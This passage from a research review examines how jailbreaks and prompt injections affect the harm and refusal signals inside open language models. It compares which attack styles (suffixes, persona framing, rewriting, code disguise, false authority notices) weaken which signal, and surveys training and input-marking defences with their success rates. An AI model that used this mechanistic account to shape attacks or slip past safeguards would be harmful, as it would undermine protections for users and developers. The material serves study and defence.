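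Wang and colleagues mainly used the final layer's activation at the last token of the prompt, so their work doesn't directly test the harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that their harm score doesn't just track alarming words, because harmless requests containing them scored low even when the model refused them. However, their pool of accepted harmless prompts included other prompts from the same dataset, which would have made these requests easier to identify as harmless.

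Chang and colleagues found a more specific problem with extracting a harm direction at the last token of the instruction. Unlike the last token of the template, this token varies between prompts, and the activation there partly represents the token itself. In their data, 84% of harmful examples ended in a word, compared with 19% of harmless ones. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the instruction's last token explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the harm signal, so the supposed harm direction mostly reflected how the instruction ended.

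Unlike topic or style, final punctuation could explain why prompts change groups between the two positions, because it most directly affects the activation at the end of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues used two of the same datasets, AdvBench for harmful prompts and Alpaca for harmless ones. Two refused harmless prompts they give as examples end in question marks. Some of their clustering may therefore reflect punctuation.

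Punctuation does not explain the result of the inverted-answer test well. If the harmfulness direction represented only how a sentence ends, adding it should not make the model answer that a harmless request could cause harm. The direction may contain one component for harm, which steering activates, and another for punctuation. Prompts' scores along the direction could therefore still vary mainly with punctuation. Researchers could address this by giving harmful and harmless prompts the same kinds of ending before calculating the direction.

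Chang and colleagues tried to correct the harm signal after the fact by subtracting its average for each final token. The corrected signals of separately pretrained models still correlated at 0.74, about as closely as their refusal signals did. The harm direction therefore carries something systematic beyond the final token. The correlation doesn't establish that this is harm, and the researchers stopped using the direction as a comparison for refusal.

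The harmfulness direction also depends on the type of harm. Zhao and colleagues calculated separate directions for several risk categories on Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to those for other categories, whereas the refusal directions were more alike, at 0.89. In the inverted-answer test on harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence, subtracting that category's harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No" every time. Subtracting the direction for adult content did too, but the direction for political campaigning worked only 32% of the time, and a direction averaged over all categories worked 52% of the time.

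A single harm score can be low because the reference prompts didn't include the relevant kind of harm. If an attack changes a request's topic as well as its presentation, the score may fall even though the model still detects the harm.

### Whether a harm signal is a belief

Zhao and colleagues call the two scores the model's "beliefs" about harmfulness and refusal. The scores measure how closely an activation resembles the average activations for two sets of prompts. The word "belief" suggests something more, such as a judgement that holds when the wording changes and influences several kinds of behaviour.

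The steering results give this interpretation some support. Steering along the same harmfulness direction could cause a refusal in one setting and a "Certainly" in another, as one would expect if the model used its judgement of harm for different purposes. But the effect varied between models and between kinds of harm, and the detector built from the harm score did poorly on some unfamiliar datasets.

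Even if the direction represents harm, a positive score on one prompt doesn't show that the model used that information. Steering shows what happens when researchers change an activation by a chosen amount, but the natural signal on a particular prompt may be too weak to affect later layers. Saying that the model "knew" a request was harmful and answered anyway would therefore be premature. For each harmful request the model accepted, researchers could ask it whether the request is harmful and compare its answer with the score.

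Zhao and colleagues are cautious about generalizing their results and describe the work as an existence proof. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024.

### Replications in newer and larger models

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, repeated the two-position analysis on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and ran further tests on models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers, a change that a single average over layers would not show.

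Chua and colleagues also calculated harm and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's answers. In the late layers, the harm directions from prompts and answers were similar, as were the two refusal directions, but harm and refusal remained nearly perpendicular. They report the same structure in five model families. The directions from answers do not depend on how the user's instruction ends, so their similarity to the directions from prompts makes it less likely that punctuation alone explains the results. However, the researchers again took their harmful prompts from AdvBench, and other differences in wording could affect both sets of directions.

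Other work found a similar separation in different settings. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that harmfulness directions are only weakly similar to refusal-related ones, and that the end-of-instruction directions distinguish prompts better in most settings. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tests separately whether a model's activations reveal harm and whether the harm direction affects refusal. It attributes failures in languages with little training data to the link between the harm direction and refusal.

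*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts peaked at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal grew towards the late layers. The two were nearly perpendicular at every layer, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10. When the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10, its effect on the likelihood of refusal words faded before the output. In this model, representing a request as harmful was apparently not enough to cause a refusal.

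In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied what information the refusal decision uses in OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The paper extracted directions for refusal and for moral judgement at the same token, just before the answer, so they don't differ in position as Zhao and colleagues' two directions did. On OLMo-3, the refusal and moral-judgement directions had a cosine similarity of 0.10.

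A low similarity can be misleading without a baseline. Activations at this token contain thousands of numbers but vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so even unrelated directions often overlap. Reblitz-Richardson estimated that the similarity between unrelated directions in OLMo-3 could reach about 0.41 by chance. The measured similarities of 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.08 in Llama were well below this. The evidence of separation is weaker in Qwen, where the similarity was 0.32 and the chance level was 0.42.

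OLMo's developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, so researchers could trace when its representations of moral content and refusal formed. The representation of moral content was nearly complete by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated it by about 40 degrees. The final refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its closest counterpart in the pretrained model, so most of it formed during later training. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's moral-judgement score barely changed (0.73 versus 0.75).

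To find out what affects refusal in OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the model's moral representation from one request to the other in 42 matched pairs. Copying larger parts had a larger effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction could produce. About three-quarters of the information that influenced refusal lay outside the moral representation.

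In similar but less extensive tests, gpt-oss-20b's refusals also depended on harm, while Llama's depended on broader moral content. The result for Qwen was inconclusive because the sample was too small. gpt-oss-20b's own reasoning could also change a refusal into compliance or the reverse, so in a reasoning model the refusal signal at the end of the prompt may not determine the response.

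## What the attacks do to the harm signal

An attack can weaken a model's harm signal, its refusal signal or both, depending on how the attacker builds it. Optimised suffixes and persona instructions mostly leave the harm signal in place and weaken the refusal signal. Rewording a request, or disguising it as code, tends to weaken the harm signal. This evidence comes from open models and plainly harmful requests. There is much less evidence on attacks that claim false authority.

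Researchers first tested this in 2023 using representation engineering, which reads and edits concepts in a model's activations. They derived a harmfulness reading for Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. The reading classified more than 90% of new instructions correctly, with or without an added hand-written jailbreak or optimised suffix. The jailbreak worked about half the time and the suffix nearly always, so the model often complied with requests that the reading still classified as harmful. The test covered only two attack texts on one model, and studies of more kinds of attack have since found exceptions.

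### Suffixes, templates and persuasion

Zhao and colleagues applied their harm and refusal scores to three kinds of jailbreak. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that a search program finds and the attacker adds after the request. An adversarial template is a fixed text with a gap for the request. Persuasion rewords the request using techniques that work on people. For each model, the researchers took only prompts that had succeeded, and the table gives the percentage they counted as harmful, meaning the harm score was above zero. The last column covers harmful requests that the model accepted without any attack.

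| Model | Suffix | Template | Persuasion | Plain request, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 100 | 41.6 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0 | 100 | 65.0 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100 | 53.5 | 75.0 | 54.6 |

The harm score almost always stayed positive under suffix attacks, and under template attacks on the two Llama models. It stayed positive less often under persuasion attacks, and some persuasion prompts had negative harm scores. Suffixes and templates generally turned the refusal score negative instead, in some cases while the harm score stayed high. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some jailbreaks suppress refusal without reversing the model's judgement of harm.

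The last column complicates this reading because, on Llama 3, the harm score missed about 41% of the plain requests that the model accepted, which is more than it missed among persuasion prompts. A low percentage for an attack therefore does not by itself show that the attack lowered the signal. The plain requests also came from a different dataset, so the columns do not compare the same requests with and without an attack. The strongest evidence that persuasion lowers the signal comes from Llama 2, where the score caught 93.9% of accepted plain requests and only 41.6% of persuasion prompts. On Qwen2, the figure for templates is about the same as for plain requests, so the templates may have had little effect.

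A score that marked every strange-looking prompt as harmful could also reach 100% on suffixes and templates, and these figures include no harmless requests with the same additions to rule that out. Among harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, the score marked none as harmful on Llama 2, 8.4% on Qwen2 and 21.5% on Llama 3. This is some reassurance, but those requests were ordinary sentences. A suffix also changes the last token of the user's message, where Zhao and colleagues measure harm, and Chang and colleagues found that the final token strongly affects the reading there.

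### Persona framing, rewriting and code disguise

Chua and colleagues examined three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, again using only prompts that had succeeded. Persona framing gives the model another identity, semantic rewriting rephrases the request so that it looks acceptable, and code disguise presents it as a programming task. The researchers projected the activations at layer 27 of 32 onto the harm and refusal directions, and compared the attacks with plain harmful and harmless prompts.

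Plain harmful prompts activated both the harm and refusal directions, and harmless prompts activated neither. Persona framing left the harm direction active but suppressed refusal, much as templates did in the Llama models that Zhao and colleagues tested. Rewriting pushed the harm reading below zero but left the refusal direction active. Code disguise suppressed both directions, which put the disguised prompts close to harmless ones.

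The low harm reading for rewriting fits the result for persuasion, since both attacks change the wording of the request. On Llama, the reading was negative at nearly every layer, so it doesn't depend on the choice of layer 27. Chua and colleagues suggest that rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-minded text. Alternatively, some rewrites may ask for something milder than the original, in which case the lower reading would be accurate for the new request.

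The refusal reading for rewriting is harder to explain. In their list of contributions, Chua and colleagues write that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt. Rewriting did not suppress it, but the model still complied. The claim in their abstract, that a jailbreak suppresses one direction or the other, fits the data better. Part of the reason for the reading may be that they calculated the refusal direction by subtracting activations on harmless prompts from activations on harmful ones, without sorting the prompts by whether the model refused. The direction may therefore respond partly to subject matter. The refusal signal may also have been active but too weak to cause a refusal.

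These readings don't show which attacks work best. Before any additional training, rewriting succeeded in 47% of attempts on Llama-3.1-8B and code disguise in 35%, even though code disguise lowered both signals. A disguised request is harder to understand, so a model may misread it and produce nothing useful to the attacker.

On Qwen-2.5-7B, prompts disguised as code again looked like harmless ones. Chua and colleagues' two descriptions of the rewriting result on this model are hard to reconcile. They report moderate to high readings on both directions for rewritten prompts in a comparison at one layer, but their layer-by-layer analysis has rewriting pushing the harm reading below zero, as it does on Llama. The Llama result is therefore the clearer evidence that rewriting weakens the harm signal.

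### The harm signal while the model writes

A model that registers no harm in a prompt may still register it in its own answer. To measure this, Chua and colleagues used their two response-side directions, which they calculated from average activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer and scaled to length 1:

*response harm direction = mean over harmful answers − mean over harmless answers*

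*response refusal direction = mean over refusals − mean over harmful answers*

The model normally refuses harmful prompts, so the researchers ablated the prompt-side refusal direction to obtain harmful answers. This gave them both refusals and harmful answers to the same prompts, so the refusal direction computed from the two sets doesn't reflect the prompts' topics. The harm direction still could, because the harmless answers respond to different prompts.

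While the model answered persona and rewriting attacks, the response-side harm reading was about as high as for plain harmful prompts, even though the rewritten prompts themselves had a negative reading. The reading was weaker for answers to code-disguised requests, but still distinct from that of harmless answers. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while generating it, even when it failed to do so in the prompt. They are less consistent about code disguise, since their discussion of limitations groups these attacks with others that the model treats as fully benign in both prompt and answer.

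"Recognises" may claim too much, because the response harm direction could be picking up topic rather than harm. The harmful and harmless answers differ in topic, and any competent model produces different activations for text about weapons and text about cooking, whether or not it represents the weapons text as harmful. Harmless answers on the same dangerous topics, such as a history of a weapon's use, would help separate topic from harm. The researchers also took each category's reading at the token where it peaked, so the figures describe peak rather than typical levels.

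The refusal reading also rose in the answers, which is odd because the direction points from harmful answers to refusals, so an answer that complies should read low. Chua and colleagues interpret the high reading as a refusal signal that arrives too late, after the prompt has committed the model to complying. Some of the answers may instead have contained a warning or disclaimer, which would also read as refusal, especially at the peak. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a high harm reading will also tend to raise the refusal reading, because the two response-side directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, compared with 0.27 on Llama.

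### Roleplay with a matched control

Chua and colleagues compared persona prompts with plain ones, so the persona text itself may have shifted their readings. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) controlled for this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then putting both into the same roleplay wrapper. Subtracting the harmless request's activations from the harmful one's cancels any effect that the wrapper has on both alike.

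The researchers took this difference at the tokens of the request, and again at the template tokens that introduce the model's answer. They then calculated how much of the difference between plain requests survived in the wrapper:

*retention = (wrapped difference · plain difference) / (length of plain difference)²*

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Suppose the plain difference is (4, 0). If the wrapped difference is (3, 1), retention is 12 / 16 = 0.75. If it is (0.4, 0.9), retention is 1.6 / 16 = 0.10, because the difference is shorter and points in a different direction.

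Without a wrapper, refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4%, depending on the model and the set of requests. They fell to at most 10.4% when averaged over the four wrappers. The table shows retention in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B for harmful AdvBench requests that the models refused without a wrapper.

| Behaviour in the wrapper | Retention at the request | Retention at the start of the answer |
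|---|---|---|
| The model no longer refuses | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| The model still refuses | not given here | 0.26–0.30 |

Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation" because the distinction between harmful and harmless is still strong at the request but weak where the answer begins.

Part of the contrast between the two positions follows from how the models work. Text that the wrapper places after the request cannot affect the activations at the request. Those activations must also differ somewhat between harmful and harmless requests because the requests contain different words, whereas the tokens that introduce the answer are the same in both cases.

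The drop in the signal at the start of the answer is closer to a change in refusal than to a loss of harm information. The model refuses the harmful request and usually answers the harmless one without the wrapper, but answers both when the wrapper succeeds, so a signal that reflected only the upcoming response would shrink in the same way. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore call this measurement "refusal transfer" and treat only the measurement at the request as harmfulness.

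For most of the models, the plain requests came with a short system message and the wrapped ones did not. The missing message could explain part of the fall in refusal. Gemma is the exception because its template has no system role, so neither version contained the message. Its retention was still 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer, so the missing message is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

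To test whether the activations at the start of the answer affect refusal, the researchers added back the difference that the wrapper had removed. In the best settings, the model refused every request in the tested group. This result is exploratory because they calculated and tested the correction on the same requests. In later experiments, they used separate requests for each step and removed the effect of individual parts of the wrapper, which reduced harmful compliance in all four models when no persona text was present. But removing the effect of the scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma. The edits evidently control refusal without restoring the models' ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

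### Prompts that claim to override the rules

Attacks that claim authority have received less attention. Hoffend (2025), a student researcher, tested some of them directly in an exploratory post on Llama-3.1-70B. The post covers 300 cases in five categories, one of which consists of 60 jailbreaks, including persona prompts, roleplay and instruction overrides. Each case has a harmless base prompt, a harmful variant and a harmless paraphrase of the base. Hoffend ran each prompt through the model, forced a single space as the next token and recorded the activation there at all 80 layers. The measure at each layer is:

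*net distance = distance(base, variant) − distance(base, paraphrase)*

Distance here is 1 minus the cosine similarity. A positive value means that the variant changed the activation more than a harmless rewording did.

For plain harmful prompts, the net distance grew through almost the whole model, peaked between layers 75 and 77, and then fell by 6% to 13%. For jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%. Hoffend considers the possibility that the model detects the attack in its middle layers and something in the late layers overrides the detection.

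The data can't support that interpretation yet. The net distance has no direction, so it registers any change in the activation, whether or not the change concerns harm. Jailbreaks also have unusual formatting, and Hoffend did not test harmless requests with the same formatting. The post calls that test the critical next step. Without it, the early peak and the fall could reflect how the model processes any prompt with a false system notice or a long story around it.

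A more basic problem with the one override example that Hoffend published is that its base and variant contain the same request, and the variant only adds a false system notice. The comparison therefore holds the harm constant and measures only the effect of the notice. The example was also the only one of the 300 cases to meet Hoffend's threshold for suppression, which requires the average distance in the early layers to exceed the average in the late layers by a set margin. In 286 cases, the distances were clearly greater in the late layers. Only 14 cases did not follow this pattern, so at least 46 of the 60 jailbreaks did.

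Hoffend does not report whether the attacks succeeded, and describes the method as comparing prompts that the model refuses. If the model refused the jailbreaks, the 51% fall cannot explain why jailbreaks work. The fall might even mean that the wrapper failed. Late layers prepare the next token, so if the model is about to give the same response with and without the notice, the two activations should become more alike. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, found that late layers had the largest causal effect on small models' output for ordinary harmful requests, though their study tested no attacks.

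Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, provide stronger evidence on overrides but did not measure a harm signal. They gave five models (4 to 32 billion parameters) the role of a company's customer service agent and sent them 300 queries. Some queries told the model directly to drop its instructions, others hid the attack in a plausible story, and the rest were harmless. They counted an attack as successful if the model abandoned its role.

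On Qwen3-4B, a probe distinguished attacks from harmless queries with at least 80% accuracy at all 36 layers. The researchers took runs in which the attack had succeeded and replaced the activation at the last prompt token with the average from runs in which the model had resisted. Through layer 18, this rarely changed the outcome, but at layer 24 it made the model resist in about 90% of cases. A further test used only prompts that sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, to remove differences in wording. Substituting the average from resisted runs raised the probability of resisting from 0.57 to 0.93, while substituting the average from successful attacks gave 0.54.

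Registering an attack is therefore separate from resisting it in this setting, as registering harm is from refusing in others. The early layers may still be more important than these results suggest, because Wen and colleagues changed only the last token, and later layers can gather the same information again from the unchanged tokens. However, a probe at the first layer may only detect words that are common in attacks, and Wen and colleagues attribute the early signal to surface form. On two collections of more varied attacks, the replacement worked only about 12% of the time, although it still worked best in the late layers.

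### Comparing the results

The table combines the findings by type of attack. "Harm signal" and "refusal signal" refer to the prompt side.

| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | Mostly stays high | Falls | Complies (Zhao and colleagues selected successful attacks) |
| Persuasion or rewriting | Often falls | Stays active on Llama-3.1-8B | Rewriting succeeds in 47% of attempts on that model |
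| Persona or roleplay | Mostly stays high | Falls | Refusals drop to between 0% and 10.4% |
| Code disguise | Close to harmless prompts | Close to harmless prompts | Succeeds in 35% of attempts on Llama-3.1-8B |
| False system notice | Not separated from the wrapper | Not measured | Hoffend reports no success rate |
| Direct override of a system role | Not measured | Not measured | The model may leave its role although a probe detects the attack |

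Only activations at the end of the instruction show whether an attack changed the harm signal. Several earlier studies seem to contradict the entries for suffixes and personas because they measured the last token of the template instead. Activations there group by the model's response, so any successful jailbreak should look harmless. According to Zhao and colleagues, these studies found that jailbreak prompts look like harmless ones inside the model, and some took this to mean that the attack had hidden the harm.

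*JBShield* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It defines a "toxic concept" as what separates harmful or jailbreak prompts from harmless ones, and a "jailbreak concept" as what separates jailbreak prompts from plain harmful ones. The toxic concept was similar whether it came from jailbreak prompts or plain harmful ones, so the models apparently still registered the harmful meaning of the jailbreak prompts. *JBShield* attributes the change in behaviour to the jailbreak concept, which can override the toxic one. However, the jailbreak concept as defined includes every difference between the two sets of prompts, such as length and format, not only the differences that cause compliance.

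If all jailbreaks worked by weakening one refusal signal, a probe trained on some of them should predict whether others succeed. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this with 10,800 attempts that combined 35 attack methods with 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on the last prompt token to predict whether an attack would succeed, using equal numbers of successes and failures. Accuracy was above 80% on three of five open models and at least 70% on the other two.

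When Kirch and colleagues left one attack method out of the training data, the probes' accuracy on that method often fell below chance, and the average was typically under 70%. They infer that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. This fits the table, in which rewriting and personas have opposite effects on the two signals. But the probes may also have learned to identify the method and predict its usual result. A probe could do well this way because success rates on one model ranged from a median of 26% for some methods to over 90% for others, but it would fail on a method it had never seen.

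All the requests in the probe's data were harmful, and the label was whether the attack worked, so the probe measures attack success rather than harm. A high score can mean that the model didn't detect the harm, or that it detected the harm and was about to comply.

### Injections with nothing harmful to register

Many prompt injections contain a request that would be acceptable from the user, such as to send meeting notes to an outside address. The action is harmful because of who wants it and where the notes go, and neither is apparent from the wording of the request.

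Researchers calculate harm directions from requests that are dangerous whoever makes them, such as those in AdvBench. An instruction to forward some notes would probably have a low harm score even without a disguise, so a low score would not show that the attack had suppressed a harm signal. The same is true of the email in EchoLeak, whose commands looked like routine business steps. In such cases, the model needs to represent who is speaking and what the user asked for, so a role probe is more suitable than a harm score. A harm signal could still appear later, for instance if the agent opened the notes and found confidential material, but none of the studies above tested this.

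Research has a similar gap on attacks that combine false authority with a harmful request. Studies of authority, such as *How Language Models Choose Sides* and the work of Wen and colleagues, track which instruction the model follows but leave out harm. Studies of harm compare attacks in which the user is the only speaker and nobody's rank is in dispute. The review of earlier work in *How Language Models Choose Sides* notes that training models to respect the hierarchy commonly makes them refuse more, which is another hint that settling conflicts and refusing are linked. *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks* (2026) comes closest to studying conflict and harm together. It reports changes in late-layer activations when a harmful request comes with a dilemma, but the dilemma does not involve a dispute over rank.

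A direct test would need four versions of each prompt: a harmful and a harmless request, each with and without the false claim of authority. The effect on the harm signal would then be:

*effect = (harmful − harmless, with the claim) − (harmful − harmless, without it)*

Hoffend's comparison cannot distinguish a claim that shifts all harm scores equally from one that weakens the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Suppose, with invented scores, that the claim lowers a harmful request from 0.30 to 0.20 and a matched harmless one from 0.05 to −0.05. The difference between the requests is 0.25 both before and after, so the effect on the distinction is zero. If the harmless score had stayed at 0.05, the difference would have fallen to 0.15, an effect of −0.10.

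None of these studies measured a harm signal inside an agent while it used tools, or inside a closed commercial model. The largest models in which they measured one had about 70 billion parameters, so evidence on the most capable models is also missing. Wen and colleagues tried their replacement method on agents and found that changing one token no longer controlled the outcome. The method was also weaker in reasoning models and in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. An agent writes many intermediate steps before it acts, and a harm or refusal signal could rise or fall at any of them, so a single reading at the end of the prompt may be a poor predictor of what the agent finally does.

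## Defences that teach or enforce the order of authority

Developers can train a model to respect the order of authority, change its input so that the source of each passage is easier to detect, or restrict what the surrounding software will do. Training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in untrusted text but can't guarantee that it won't, while software restrictions can give guarantees only for the actions they cover.

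### Training on compatible and conflicting instructions

Wallace and colleagues trained a model on lower-ranking instructions that were compatible with higher-ranking ones and on others that conflicted with them. For the compatible examples, they split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, put the parts in different messages, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For the conflicting examples, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if it could not proceed otherwise. To cover web browsing, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to train a second model to write injections that confused the first. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as a conflict, so their scheme did not allow for a user who asks an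 agent to follow the steps on a page.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained without them. They report that robustness improved by up to 63% on their main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including jailbreaks. Describing the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well than training. The trained model was also more likely to refuse or ignore harmless requests written to look like attacks.

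The jailbreak result is weak evidence that the model had learned to rank sources. For this test, Wallace and colleagues put the jailbreak text in the system message, the highest rank in their scheme. Comparing ranks alone would not have made the model resist it, so the improvement probably came from greater caution or from recognising how attacks are worded.

### IH-Challenge

In March 2026, OpenAI released IH-Challenge, a dataset that Guo and colleagues designed to avoid three problems in training models to follow the order of authority. A model may fail a test because the task is hard, not because it ranked the instructions wrongly. A language model acting as judge may reward bad answers, which the model in training then learns to produce. And a model can score well by refusing everything that looks suspicious.

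Their definition of correct behaviour starts with all possible answers and goes down the hierarchy, narrowing the set at each level:

*allowed answers = answers allowed so far ∩ answers that satisfy this level, if any remain; otherwise, answers allowed so far*

Suppose the system message requires valid JSON. If the user asks for the word "kiwi", the model should return JSON containing that word. If the user asks for plain prose, no answer satisfies both instructions, so the model should follow only the JSON rule. Guo and colleagues explain that the model should ignore only the conflicting instructions, although the formula, read literally, discards everything at a level when one part of it conflicts.

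Each task has a simple high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that grades the answer. Some tasks have one constraint, while others combine two to six. In a third group, the model must find something in a message and report it in a strict format. In the last group, a harmless request looks forbidden, and refusing it counts as failure. For example, the system message might include a password and a statement that it isn't confidential.

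During training, an attacking model without safety training fills the empty slot. It tries a message on the current version of the model being trained, receives the grade and revises the message, up to a fixed number of attempts. The trained model then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that passed more likely. The attacker never changes, but its messages get harder because it tests them against an improving model.

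The training produced the gain in GPT-5-Mini's average score mentioned earlier. The separate tests show where it came from and what it cost.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Resists system–user conflicts | 84% | 95% |
| Resists developer–user conflicts | 83% | 95% |
| Resists system–developer conflicts | 86% | 86% |
| Resists injections in OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
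| Resists injections in CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Answers harmless requests from IH-Challenge | 79% | 100% |
| Answers harmless requests based on TensorTrust | 91% | 90% |
| Wins against OpenAI's o1 on ordinary chat requests | 71% | 66% |

The perfect score on harmless IH-Challenge requests comes from tasks much like those in training. TensorTrust, a collection of attacks and defences from an online game, is a more independent test of over-refusal, and the model's results on it hardly changed. Scores on science and mathematics questions also held steady, but the quality of ordinary chat fell slightly.

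Guo and colleagues also trained a version of the model without the harmless requests that look forbidden in its training data. It was slightly more robust on average (95.7% against 94.1%), but it did worse on over-refusal tests (an average of 83.1% against 95.0%) and was less helpful on safety-sensitive requests (61.3% against 77.3%).

Training on harmless conflicts also reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour on harmful requests, from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system prompt contained a safety policy. The policy turns a harmful request into a conflict between the system prompt and the user, and Guo and colleagues suggest that this is why the training helped. They measured only behaviour, so the improvement could come from a stronger harm signal, a stronger link from that signal to refusal, or better obedience to the policy.

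The most demanding test used 127 paid workers, who could refine their attacks after each attempt and shared a bounty for success. They defeated GPT-5-Mini on 36.2% of tasks and the trained model on 11.7%, despite making more attempts per task against the trained model (about 52, compared with 33). The trained model failed on 0.4% of attempts. The tasks again came from IH-Challenge, so the figures may not apply to agents with many tools and long histories.

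### Separate channels for instructions and data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposed that applications give a language model their instructions and the data to be processed as two separate inputs. Early telephone networks needed a similar separation because they carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could get free calls by playing the right tone into the handset. Telephone companies fixed this by giving control signals their own channel.

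Before the two inputs reach the model, a program joins them with reserved tokens in between and removes any text in the data that could imitate those tokens. The researchers then fine-tune the model on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data, and train it to ignore that instruction. Wallace and colleagues' hierarchy extends the same idea from two levels to several.

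The filter stops an attacker from producing a genuine separator, but the model's training still determines whether it obeys instructions in the data. In tests on Llama and Mistral models, the success rate of every hand-written attack fell below 2%. An automated attack that used the model's gradients to search for effective text still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%.

*SecAlign* (2024) changed the training method. Each training input contains a legitimate task and an injected one, and comes with two answers. The good answer does the legitimate task and the bad answer does the injected one. Training uses direct preference optimisation, which compares the current model's probability *p* for each answer with the probability *p₀* from a frozen copy of the original model:

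*margin = β × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))]*

*loss = −log σ(margin)*

The function σ converts the margin to a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the margin. Before training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves the probability of the bad one, then with β = 1 the margin is about 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.22. The model therefore learns both to give the good answer and to avoid the bad one. *SecAlign* presents the method as one layer of protection, and the method does not cover jailbreaks.

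*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) found that SecAlign training can make a larger model much worse at agent tasks, even without an attack. Llama-3.3-70B completed 59.8% of the tasks in AgentDojo without the training and 6.2% with it. The training data always had the injection at the end, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction it saw. In AgentDojo, that is often the user's request, and the model responded to it with an empty message.

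The researchers moved about half of the injections to the beginning of the data and had the original model write the training answers, instead of an older model with a different style. The new version completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model. A version trained with the new answers but without the varied positions completed only 15.5% of the tasks.

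The defended Llama model scored above the undefended model's 59.8% because the training also corrected its tendency to repeat tool calls or fail to produce them. This gain appeared only on that model, so it shouldn't be read as a general benefit of the defence. On Qwen3.6-27B, the share of completed tasks fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%, while attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

### A role mark on every token

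In an ordinary chat template, only a few tokens carry the label, and their influence may fade over a long document. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, put the role into every token. In an ordinary model, a token's starting vector, its embedding, is the same whoever wrote the text. Their method adds a second vector that depends only on the role:

*input vector = token embedding + role embedding*

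The model learns four role embeddings, one each for system text, user text, outside data and its own output. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, these add 16,384 parameters, which is negligible in a model with billions. A command in a web page and the same command from the user enter the first layer as different vectors, and an attacker cannot change the role embedding by changing the text.

Role embeddings helped most when the training data contained no attacks. For Llama-2-13B, they raised average resistance to four types of injection from 51% to 66%. The largest improvement was against text that imitates a finished exchange, where resistance rose from 7% with special separator tokens alone to 40% with role embeddings. When the training data included attacks, models with separator tokens already resisted 99% of similar attacks, so role embeddings could add little.

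Wu and colleagues then placed hostile text at both the beginning and the end of the data, although training had placed it only at the end. Average resistance fell to 83% with separator tokens and 90% with role embeddings. Role embeddings, which add the role to every token, therefore helped with unfamiliar placements but did not fully prevent the drop in resistance. The experiments covered single exchanges with models of 8 and 13 billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledge limited robustness against adaptive attacks.

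*ASIDE* (2025) marks data by applying the same fixed rotation to every data token's embedding, while leaving the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged. In two dimensions, a quarter turn would change (3, 1) into (−1, 3). Rotation preserves the length of each vector and the angles between the rotated vectors, so the data's words keep their relations to one another. Because the rotation is fixed, further training can't gradually shrink the difference between instructions and data at the input, as it could with a learned role embedding.

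Both methods depend on software that assigns the right role, and a clear mark at the input doesn't force later layers to use it.

### Whether training teaches roles or shortcuts

Most tests of these defences put the attack in the low-ranking role in both training and evaluation, so a model that has only memorised attacks can pass. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *The Illusion of Role Separation* by moving the same suspicious sentence between roles.

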